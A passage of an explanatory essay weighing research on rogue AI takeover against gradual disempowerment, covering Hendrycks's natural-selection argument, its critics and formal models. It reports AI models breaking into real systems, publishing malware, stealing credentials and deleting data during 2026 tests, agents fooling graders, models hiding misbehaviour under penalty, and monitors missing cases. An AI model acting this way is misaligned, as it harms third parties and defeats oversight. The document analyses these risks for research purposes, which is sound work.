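# Natural selection, gradual disempowerment and rogue AI: which risks should researchers study?

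## Two ways humans could lose control, and the case for studying rogue AI first

Humans could lose control of their future to artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. An AI system could work against the people who built it and take over, or people could gradually hand decisions over to machines, even if no machine works against anyone. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI has dealt with takeover. In a smaller body of work, some researchers argue that the gradual transfer needs separate study, but there is disagreement about how much study it needs.

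In the takeover scenario, a company trains an AI system that outperforms its staff at most work, but training leaves the system with an aim that nobody chose. The system behaves well in every test because that is the surest way to be released and gain wider access. Customers soon use it to run factories, power grids and parts of the armed forces. During a war or a severe cyberattack, when people can no longer manage without the system, it stops following instructions.

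The slow story has no such moment. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how a series of ordinary successes could lead to it. A financial firm adopts an AI trading system and beats its rivals, so the rivals adopt one too. Politicians win elections with AI advisers. Some years later, a company board overrules its software and the share price plunges, and officials find that they do not understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Each handover made sense to the people who made it. They still hold their positions, but their decisions matter less and less.

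A rogue AI is one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and acts to gain or keep power against human wishes. Structural risk is danger that comes from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology, rather than from one faulty system or malicious user. Alignment is how well a system satisfies what humans want. AI researchers mostly use the word for AI systems, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to economies and states. In this sense, an economy can become less aligned even while each program in it does what its owner asks.

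These terms classify the causes of disasters, and a single disaster can have several. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) classes rogue AI as an "internal" cause and races between companies or countries as an "environmental/structural" one. It also places Hendrycks's argument that natural selection may favour selfish AI systems under races. Both kinds of cause can contribute to the same disaster, as when a race pushes a company into releasing a rogue system that more testing would have caught.

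### How the slow story took shape

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists both dangers. One is a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals. The other is a "whimper", a slow ending in which evolution wears away what people value. Human evolution is slow because human generations are long, but machine minds could copy and modify themselves almost at once. Among such fast copiers, agents that spend some of their resources on unproductive pleasures, which Bostrom calls "hobbyists", fall behind agents that spend everything on growth. The hobbyists could die out unless property rights were perfect, in which case they would keep what they own and shrink only as a share of the whole.

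A tax on the non-hobbyists would help, but only if every society imposed it, because a society without the tax would outgrow the rest. Bostrom concluded that the only escape might be a single decision-maker at the highest level, possibly a democratic world government. He offered this as a "suggestive narrative", not a proof.

In the late 2010s, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories capture only the last step in a chain of causes. Under their structural view of risk, the test is whether the danger would remain if one person had behaved differently. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may help more to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

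Their best example, though small, is the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but better vision software would not have helped.

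In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano traced both stories to one technical failure. In the slow story, machine learning becomes very good at whatever people can measure quickly and lags at what they actually care about. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade voters than to help them work out what is true. Companies get better at pursuing profit and police forces at keeping complaint counts low, until human reasoning has little influence on what happens. In the fast story, training also produces systems that seek to expand their own influence. Tests do not weed them out, because doing well on tests is a good way to gain influence. These systems behave well until some shock makes recovery impossible.

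Christiano presents both halves as what happens "if we fail to solve intent alignment", that is, if AI systems do not try to do what their operators want. A slow catastrophe of this kind is therefore a reason to study misalignment that looks like success for years, not to move researchers away from alignment.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observed that technical work on catastrophic risk had mostly studied one human delegating to one AI system. They expected this arrangement to become outdated soon after anyone got it to work, because owners would sell copies of the system and competitors would imitate it. Success with single systems could even do harm if companies then released many of them, each serving its own client, before anyone understood how they would interact. Critch and Krueger also described a future in which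 autonomous companies trade mainly with one another and people lose their bargaining power.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) turns that possibility into a story about a "production web". Companies adopt AI management software because it helps them. The most automated companies work faster and prefer to deal with others like themselves, so control gradually passes from people to machines. Governments cannot agree on when to slow down. Eventually, automated firms in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing supply all of one another's needs. Nothing in their business depends on human welfare, and they deplete the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. The story is fiction and includes no estimate of how likely any of this is. Its most important assumption is that people fail to coordinate during the long period when the web is still making them richer.

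Kasirzadeh (2024) named the two kinds of path in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse. Researchers usually treat these disruptions, such as manipulation, false information, surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical issues, and Kasirzadeh hopes the second hypothesis will bring the people who study them into the debate on extinction. The production web does not quite fit this hypothesis, because it does its damage by working smoothly rather than through a breakdown.

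### Why rogue AI might come first

Someone can favor studying rogue AI first without rejecting the risk of gradual disempowerment. The case for this order rests on a theory of why capable AI systems might seek power. As Kasirzadeh explains, the theory has two parts. First, intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any aim. Second, very different aims call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to get rid of humans, even without malice, because they might turn it off.

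A takeover could also come sooner. It requires only one sufficiently capable system, perhaps inside a single laboratory, whereas an economy that no longer needs people requires years of adoption by firms and governments. Christiano, whose slow story assumes fairly broad deployment of AI, writes that the faster progress goes, the more he expects something like the sudden takeover he otherwise treats as a caricature. Anyone who expects rapid progress therefore has a reason to prepare for a takeover first.

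Bostrom argued that trial and error is useless against an existential disaster because nobody gets to learn from the first one. A deceptive system makes this worse, since it would hide warning signs and resist correction once exposed. A slow loss of influence, by contrast, shows up in wages, ownership and who makes which decisions. People could study it as it unfolded, with better information than they have today and more capable AI to help them. On this view, researchers can put off much of the work on slower harms but not the work on takeover.

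The last argument for studying rogue AI first is that research on it seems more likely to make progress. Hendrycks and colleagues call its problems "more technical" than those of misuse, races or careless organisations, and divide them into systems gaming a flawed measure of success, goal drift, power-seeking and deception. Researchers can design experiments on each of these. For example, they can build a situation in which a model scores higher by cheating and count how often it cheats. Gradual disempowerment is harder to test because researchers can't rerun an economy under different conditions. 80,000 Hours, which calls power-seeking AI a "particularly concerning" threat, says it is unclear what the best interventions against gradual disempowerment would be, and lists the possible lack of good solutions among its reasons for ranking that problem lower.

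The argument about time to react is the least secure of these. Slow change helps only if people can see it and still reverse it. Bostrom thought the only feasible way to avoid an evolutionary whimper might be to never let the process start, and Christiano doubts that most people would ever agree that things had gone wrong. Critch and Krueger give precedents in both directions. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, competing trading programs interacted in a way that none of their owners had planned. The ozone case is more encouraging, but it involved one class of chemicals with a measurable effect, whereas AI would be spreading through every industry at once and each adopter would have something to gain.

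### What the incidents of 2026 add

The best recent evidence of rogue AI comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in every prompt that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. They were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions.

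Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. After failing to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, it found a free email provider and opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it shared a name with the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third-party accounts and stopped when it realised that they were real, but in most reruns it continued. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

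Anthropic had found the first three cases by searching 141,006 test runs, and in July it described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had changed its mind and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs. It now saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could do harm. In the four cases, the company found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. That finding does not cover a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that incident, after testers had deliberately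 given it access.

None of the four cases is rogue AI, because the models were pursuing the goal the testers had set, but they do resemble it. Mythos 5 acquired an account and other people's credentials because they were useful for its task, and the theory of power-seeking predicts the same behaviour on a far larger scale.

Anthropic's follow-up work supports the claim that these problems are well suited to experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is hard to interpret because, in the replication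 of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's own account of where it was.

Anthropic also favours a non-technical remedy, which is to pace frontier AI development in a coordinated and verifiable way so that safety research can keep up. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so researchers who study misbehaving models also face a structural problem here.

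Researchers and funding are limited. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that misuse and abrupt takeover had motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. Researchers can't all switch easily to gradual disempowerment. An engineer who is good at testing models may have little to offer on the future of tax systems, and 80,000 Hours suggests that economists, historians and political scientists may be especially useful on gradual disempowerment. But grants and training places can go to either problem, so the people who allocate them have to decide how to divide them between the two.

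## The argument from natural selection, and the reply that humans breed AI

People who argue for studying rogue AI first see a dangerous system as the result of a failure in training. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that such systems could spread even if most developers trained theirs well. He expects companies and armies to keep copying whichever systems help them compete. After many rounds of copying, he argues, the most influential systems will tend to deceive people, seek power and follow rules only loosely.

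### Why selection might favour selfish AI

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three. Users will adapt agents to different jobs, so the agents will differ in their goals and abilities. Developers reuse code, data and designs, so traits carry over from one version to the next. Customers adopt some systems and abandon others, so some variants spread faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also lists this selection pressure as one that could matter more in future. Web browsers already evolve this way. Users left Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on the technology underlying Chrome, the rival that had beaten it.

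Meeting the conditions for natural selection proves little by itself. Hendrycks points out that car designs and musical genres meet them too, and neither threatens humanity. His conclusion also requires that selection usually produces selfish behaviour. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information at others' expense, whether or not one intends to. Male lions that kill their rivals' cubs are selfish in this sense because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A program that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense too, even if it has no concept of a human. This definition is much broader than the everyday one, and a system can meet it simply by being useful to its buyer.

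A more specific argument is that competition favors agents with fewer constraints. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own agent not to get caught breaking the law. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also commit a crime when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. It may rarely do so, but over many decisions it should do slightly better, so other companies copy it.

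That reasoning holds only where weaker constraints bring a net gain. A reputation for honesty may be worth more than an occasional undetected fraud, since few customers would give their bank details to an agent that might cheat them. Hendrycks replies that people can choose agents only by what they can see, so an agent that merely appears useful can also spread. He also lists being hard to switch off as an advantage. A company is more likely to keep an agent it depends on for its daily operations than one it can easily remove.

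Cooperation evolves in nature too, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people. Under reciprocity, animals help those that are likely to return the favour. He expects this to work only while humans have something to offer, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Under group selection, cooperative groups outcompete divided ones, but a group made up only of AIs would outcompete one that included less capable humans.

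Kin selection explains why animals help their relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that a gene for helping spreads when

relatedness × benefit > cost.

Benefit and cost here mean gains and losses in reproduction. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favours helping a sibling if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but correcting it does not change his conclusion. The relatedness between humans and AIs is close to zero, so no benefit to humans would be large enough for selection to favour AIs that help them at a cost to themselves. AIs that share code would have reason to favour one another.

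In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts this picture with the usual story of a rogue optimiser, in which the only AI that matters is in a leading laboratory, intends to disempower humanity and pursues one objective to the extreme. He instead imagines many agents, some of which cause harm without any intent, and a gradual loss of human control. He doubts that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser would last long, because it would have to compete with AIs that did not waste effort on paperclips. The two views imply different research priorities. A perfect method for aligning one system would solve most of the rogue-optimiser problem, but in Hendrycks's picture another developer could gain an advantage by not using it.

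### How much selection would it take?

The Price equation gives a way to put numbers on the dispute. It describes how the average of any trait, z, changes from one generation to the next when individuals differ in fitness, f, the number of copies they leave. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that amounts to this:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / average f + average change in z from parent to copy.

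The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term covers changes made during copying, such as retraining, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

Suppose that 1% of agents are weakly constrained and that each leaves 1.05 copies for every one that a stricter agent leaves. Let z be 1 for weakly constrained agents and 0 for the others, so that the average of z is the weakly constrained share. If copying is exact, the last term is zero. The covariance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05, or 0.000495, and average fitness is 1.0005, so the share rises from 1% to about 1.05% in one generation. The ratio of weakly constrained to strict agents grows by 5% every generation, so it goes from 1:99 to 1:1 in about 94 generations.

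How long 94 generations take depends on what counts as a generation. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, put one cycle of training and deployment at three months to a year, so 94 generations would take at least 23 years. Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. At that rate, 94 generations could pass in less than an hour, too fast for anyone to respond.

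Humans can also select against weakly constrained agents by removing some of them before anyone copies them. If these agents have a 5% advantage in copying, each leaves on average 1.05 × (1 − the removal rate) copies. A modest amount of policing would be enough to cancel that advantage, because removing more than about 4.8% of these agents per generation brings the average below one and their share falls.

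But people can remove only the agents they recognise. Suppose a tenth of the weakly constrained agents behave well whenever anyone checks, their copies do the same, and this puts them at no disadvantage. Even if humans deleted all the other weakly constrained agents at once, the hidden ones would keep multiplying and would make up half the population after about 141 generations. The deletions would have delayed this by only 47 generations. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about how strongly competition favours weak constraints and how well people can find the agents that have them.

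### The case that humans are breeding AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition of natural selection but draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what survives. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but most breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing.

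Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated by this test. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from GPT-4 through natural competition. People also generally try to weed out systems that deceive or seek power. Unlike evolution in the wild, AI development has no separate family lines in which small changes could accumulate, because companies borrow ideas from one another and redesign systems in large leaps. But domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal AI on purpose, just as some people breed fighting dogs.

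Market competition does not necessarily make products more dangerous either. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although critics had predicted that competition would wear down its safety standards. In *The Selfish Machine*, a version of the argument for general readers, Boudry (2025) extends the point to rivalry between states, arguing that even a hostile government has no use for an AI that turns against its makers.

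These precedents support only the conclusion that competition can reward safety when buyers value it and can see it. A plane crash is public, and investigators can usually trace it to an airline or a manufacturer. An AI agent that hides a fraud, however, may enrich its owner without the victims noticing. Hendrycks also cites aviation, but as a model for regulating AI, and he warns that aviation's rules came after fatal accidents and that AI rules need to be in place before such accidents happen.

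Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor and that engineers understand its inner workings less well. They reply that breeders shaped plants and animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. That is true, but breeding sometimes had bad results, as when it reactivated dormant genes that made some potato varieties poisonous.

Hendrycks anticipated much of this in his appendix, where he defends his decision not to separate artificial from natural selection. People who choose an AI often choose whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices pass on competitive pressure rather than resist it. If one developer breeds out selfish traits, another can sell a more effective system that still has them. Companies may also be unable to remove a system once they depend on it. Selecting against a trait also works badly when those who have it can tell when they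 are likely to be punished. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learned to restrain themselves when others were watching.

Boudry and Friederich find the argument about deception close to circular, since an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian account would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The charge of circularity holds for AIs that plan to deceive, but not for selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, which requires no plan. If some systems happen to behave worse in situations that testers never check, testing won't remove them. The point about gradual build-up is stronger, because it depends on what developers notice, and Hendrycks gives no measurements of that.

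The disagreement narrows over feral AI, meaning AIs that copy themselves without human supervision and compete for computing power and money. Boudry and Friederich agree that dangerous selfishness could evolve in such AIs. Even then, they think a very intelligent AI might plan its own development instead of being shaped by blind selection. Their point about Darwinism would then hold, but people would have lost control either way. Working on the paper left Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, though he still worries about other disasters, and made Boudry take the evolutionary danger more seriously.

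### From verbal arguments to models

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different objection in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He asked why Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80% without building a formal model. He wanted such a model to include two facts. The first is that people will copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least initially, and few people want ruthless assistants. The second is that people can use the tools of principal-agent theory, the branch of economics about paying someone to act for you when your interests differ.

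Harris has since built a model that meets part of this request, as have Lo and Zhao. In Harris's model, AIs design their own successors, but humans decide how much computing power each one gets. Even with this control, if fooling human evaluators adds to the reproductive success an AI gets from its real ability, both ability and deception evolve. Harris suggests granting computing power according to objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. That would remove one reward for flattery, but it would also favour whatever is easy to measure, which is how Christiano's slow catastrophe begins. The model also leaves out AIs communicating with each other or adapting to human behaviour.

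Lo and Zhao come closer to Cowen's second request. In their model, an AI can spend some of its resources on helping humans or put everything into replication. Humans reward the helpful ones, but sometimes misjudge which those are. Helping takes over completely when

(2 × accuracy − 1) × reward ≥ cost of helping.

The formula resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. The reward must be at least twice the cost if people judge correctly 75% of the time, and no reward is large enough if their judgement is no better than chance. This fills a gap in Hendrycks's argument, because humans can make helpfulness advantageous for AIs even though the two are not kin, provided humans can recognise helpfulness and still control something that AIs need.

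Some helpfulness can survive even without such rewards, because copies of one model share software and data centres and can all fail together. After such a failure, people may choose to restore the models that have served them well. But this preserves only a little helpfulness. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, where such failures occur in 2% of generations and helping uses a tenth of an AI's resources, at most a fifth of the AIs' behaviour is helpful. By their formulas, none of it is helpful if people pick the right systems less than about 86% of the time, or if the AIs' own capacity to recover exceeds about a fifth of what humans provide.

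Their results on punishment show that removing bad agents is more complicated than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose evaluators make mistakes 10% of the time, and that helping reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Real compliance is then the best strategy only if the penalty cuts a flagged agent's copies by between about 12% and 56%. Selfishness remains advantageous under a lighter penalty, while a heavier one harms honest agents flagged by mistake so much that faking becomes the better strategy. So people who want to breed safe AI may gain more from better tests than from harsher punishment.

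Lo and Zhao also point out that people have an incentive to leave the judging to others, because checking AIs takes effort while everyone shares the benefit of well-behaved ones. Their model makes strong assumptions, including that selfish AI activity directly reduces human population growth. It is better suited to working out which conditions matter than to forecasting.

### What recent AI systems suggest

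The incidents and tests of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether developers can breed out an unwanted trait, though they do not amount to evolution over many generations. The critics can point to Anthropic's newer models, which were much less willing than Mythos 5 to do severe harm in a simulated exercise, so developers can make large changes between one model and the next. But the newer models' behaviour also seemed to depend on whether they took their surroundings to be real. Such a trait is hard to select against because most selection happens in tests.

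Other evidence favours Hendrycks. Lo and Zhao cite 2025 work in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also describe a 2026 OpenAI evaluation of roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers kept the highest-scoring agents from such a test, they could select for skill at beating the grader.

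AI has not gone feral in any of these cases. Even in the Mythos 5 incident, the malicious package spread to outside systems but the model did not. But AI systems are already taking over part of the breeder's job, since, as Harris notes, they play a growing role in designing their successors. Boudry and Friederich think how variants are selected matters more than where they come from, so in their view AI remains domesticated as long as people do the selecting. People will have less control over the selection if they come to rely on AI to tell them which successor is safe.

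### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks wants people to weaken the evolutionary pressure as well as improve individual systems. He proposes several overlapping safeguards because he expects each to fail in different cases.

The safeguards begin with the objectives used in training. Developers could have an AI simulate a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different ethical theories bargain over what it should do, so that it takes no single value to an extreme. But AIs find loopholes in their objectives. In a boat-racing game, one agent circled endlessly to hit the same three targets, scoring more points than players that finished the course. Rewards also cannot remove behaviour that an AI hides during training.

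He therefore adds internal safeguards. An artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, could keep working when nobody is watching, and other software could inspect an AI for harmful plans. Researchers might also train AIs to report their beliefs honestly, although an AI that believed its own excuses would pass an honesty test. Neural networks may also be too complex for anyone to inspect fully.

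The institutions Hendrycks favours are regulation and an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that cooperate to stop any one of them from seizing power. The group would fail if one member became stronger than all the others combined, and the result would be catastrophic if its members colluded against humans. He wants the group to remain dependent on people, but concedes that evolution would tend to reduce this dependence because AIs could work more efficiently without human involvement.

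Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, and against building AIs that can suffer or would deserve rights. Rights would limit people's freedom to decide which systems to copy and which to delete, the freedom that, in Boudry and Friederich's terms, keeps AI domesticated. The advice assumes that developers could tell whether an AI they had built deserved rights. His most ambitious proposal is for companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures". It is his only proposal that would remove the cause of the problem, but it would require competitors to cooperate to a degree he calls unprecedented.

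## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without an AI revolt

Hendrycks's argument depends on harmful AIs outcompeting harmless ones, but Kulveit and colleagues' does not. In January 2025 they argued that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they need people's participation, and that people could lose their influence as AI removed that need. A shorter version of their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

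The argument runs through six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them doing so: people steer them on purpose, and they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
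5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law in its favour.
6. If all of them drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Explicit alignment is when people steer society on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from people depending on each other's work. Someone who buys a coffee relies on farmers, hauliers and baristas, most of whom work for their own benefit. Nobody has to campaign for the coffee, and the customer can pay for it because somebody else needs the customer's work. Kulveit and colleagues think most alignment is implicit, and that people overlook it because "we have never seen its absence". Even dictatorships that abolished elections needed people to grow food and guard the prisons.

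The last claim is the hardest to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also have no realistic way of regaining their influence. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe explains how people might lose influence, which is not enough to show that the loss would be permanent.

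### Three systems that could stop needing people

Companies adopt AI because their rivals do. A company can copy a trained system for the cost of the computing, but every human expert needs years of education. Employers also owe their staff minimum wages, safe conditions and social security contributions, and AI brings few such costs.

People may act on forecasts of automation before AI can do their jobs. A student who expects software to read X-rays within ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists and more reason to buy the software. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". It can speed up automation even if the forecast was too optimistic about the technology.

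Wages could rise for years in the meantime. The paper's only chart of the economy shows wages climbing as AI takes over more tasks, then collapsing before it has taken over all of them. The chart follows simulations by Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. As long as enough tasks still need people, human labour is scarce and well paid. Past a certain threshold, it stops being scarce and wages fall. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, notes that this is one of several scenarios and that it assumes a limit to how complex useful work can become. Without that limit, people keep their share of income, at least initially. People therefore couldn't tell from rising wages which of these paths the economy was on.

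The paper applies evolution to cultural ideas, much as Hendrycks applies it to AI systems. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember and repeat it. Recipes, crafts and money spread partly because they helped the communities that used them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat an ideology without being harmed by it, so this limit on harmful ideas could disappear.

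The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative persona that users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues concede that Sydney did little harm. Much of its fame also came from people sharing it, so it is at most a first step towards ideas that don't need human hosts.

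Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous of the three systems because people notice when they cannot find work but may not notice that AI has changed what they want. This contrast is too sharp, since rising incomes could also hide a loss of economic influence. But Sahoo is right that boycotts and elections offer little protection against a change that people welcome. It is also hard to say which changes count as a loss, because culture has always shaped what people want. Kulveit and colleagues observe that many past societies would have found the modern Western ideal of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

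States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper attributes much of the spread of schooling and political rights to this need, since governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had to offer them something in return. Rentier states, which live on outside income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less. They tax people little, people take less part in politics, and rulers spend the outside income on keeping elites and the army loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble these states.

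The analogy understates the danger in one respect. An oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler with autonomous weapons and AI surveillance might not need them, and might be able to stop a protest before it began. But democracy doesn't depend only on the state needing its citizens. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Strong institutions may outlast the need for citizens that helped to create them, but no country has yet stopped needing its people entirely.

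### Richer, with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than before but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 10 units a year, of which households control 60% and companies and other organisations control the rest. AI then raises output to 100 units, while the households' share falls to 10%. Their income has grown from 6 units to 10, so they can buy two-thirds more if prices stay the same. But the organisations, which AI now largely runs, control 90 units instead of 4. Producers now have much less reason to care what households want, because organisations outspend households by nine to one, when households used to outspend them by three to two.

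In the same example, households can become absolutely disempowered if land and energy become more expensive. Suppose they originally spent 3 of their 6 units on food, housing and heating. With an income of 10, they can still afford these as long as the price rises to no more than about 3.3 times its original level, relative to other goods. If the supply of land and energy stayed fixed, and buyers as a whole kept spending the same fraction of their money on them, the price would rise tenfold along with output. The same food, housing and heating would then cost 30, and households could buy only a third of it with their whole income, even if software and entertainment were almost free. If supply tripled, they could buy all of it, but it would take their whole income.

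So relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment only if AI competes with people for resources whose supply grows too slowly, and if nobody reserves enough of those resources for people.

### Why the systems may not correct one another

A government could, for example, tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have a reason to keep those citizens productive and cooperative. Under large-scale redistribution, people would come to depend on the state for their income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. The state could then threaten to cut their payments, and they could no longer put pressure on it by withholding taxes or labour.

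Pensioners already live partly on state payments without losing their political influence, but their governments still need workers. Redistribution makes good government more important. This does not mean redistribution would fail, and people who had lost their wages would be even worse off without it.

Other remedies also move the problem elsewhere. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they may read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whatever is manipulating the voters. Influence between systems can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape law and public attitudes.

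### Would owning the machines be enough?

Humans own the capital today, so if they lost their wages they might live on the profits from machines' work. *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* (Millidge, 2025) argues that they could still lose power, as the landed aristocracy did. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English case. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their power, in many countries peacefully. Factories and railways came to matter more than farmland, and much of the growth went to new firms that the aristocrats did not own. Modern investors can buy index funds that cover the whole stock market, but these funds hold established companies, and a new technology may enrich mainly start-ups.

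Millidge adds an arithmetic argument. If 1% of value goes to newcomers in each round of investment and never comes back, the original owners' share halves in 69 rounds and falls to a tenth in about 230. Millidge suspects that more than half of new value already goes to newcomers. If half of value went to them each round, four rounds would reduce the original owners' share to about 6%.

However, humanity loses out only if the leak goes to AIs. The aristocrats lost to industrialists, who were also human, and under present law an AI cannot own property. Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build agents that act independently of human wishes, though he expects some to appear eventually. A reader of the post objected that people with loyal and competitive AIs would keep most of the capital, like aristocrats who had their own share of the industrialists working for them. Another pointed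 out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. This is true, but it fits Millidge's claim, since he expects people to be rich without being in charge.

Millidge's point about control is harder to answer. Shareholders know less about a company than its managers do and seldom direct it from day to day. If AIs managed the companies, people could own every share and still have little say. His argument shows that ownership does not guarantee control, but it does not show that ownership will pass to AIs. Even if humans as a whole kept the capital, those who owned none would need others to share it.

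### Would people still have work?

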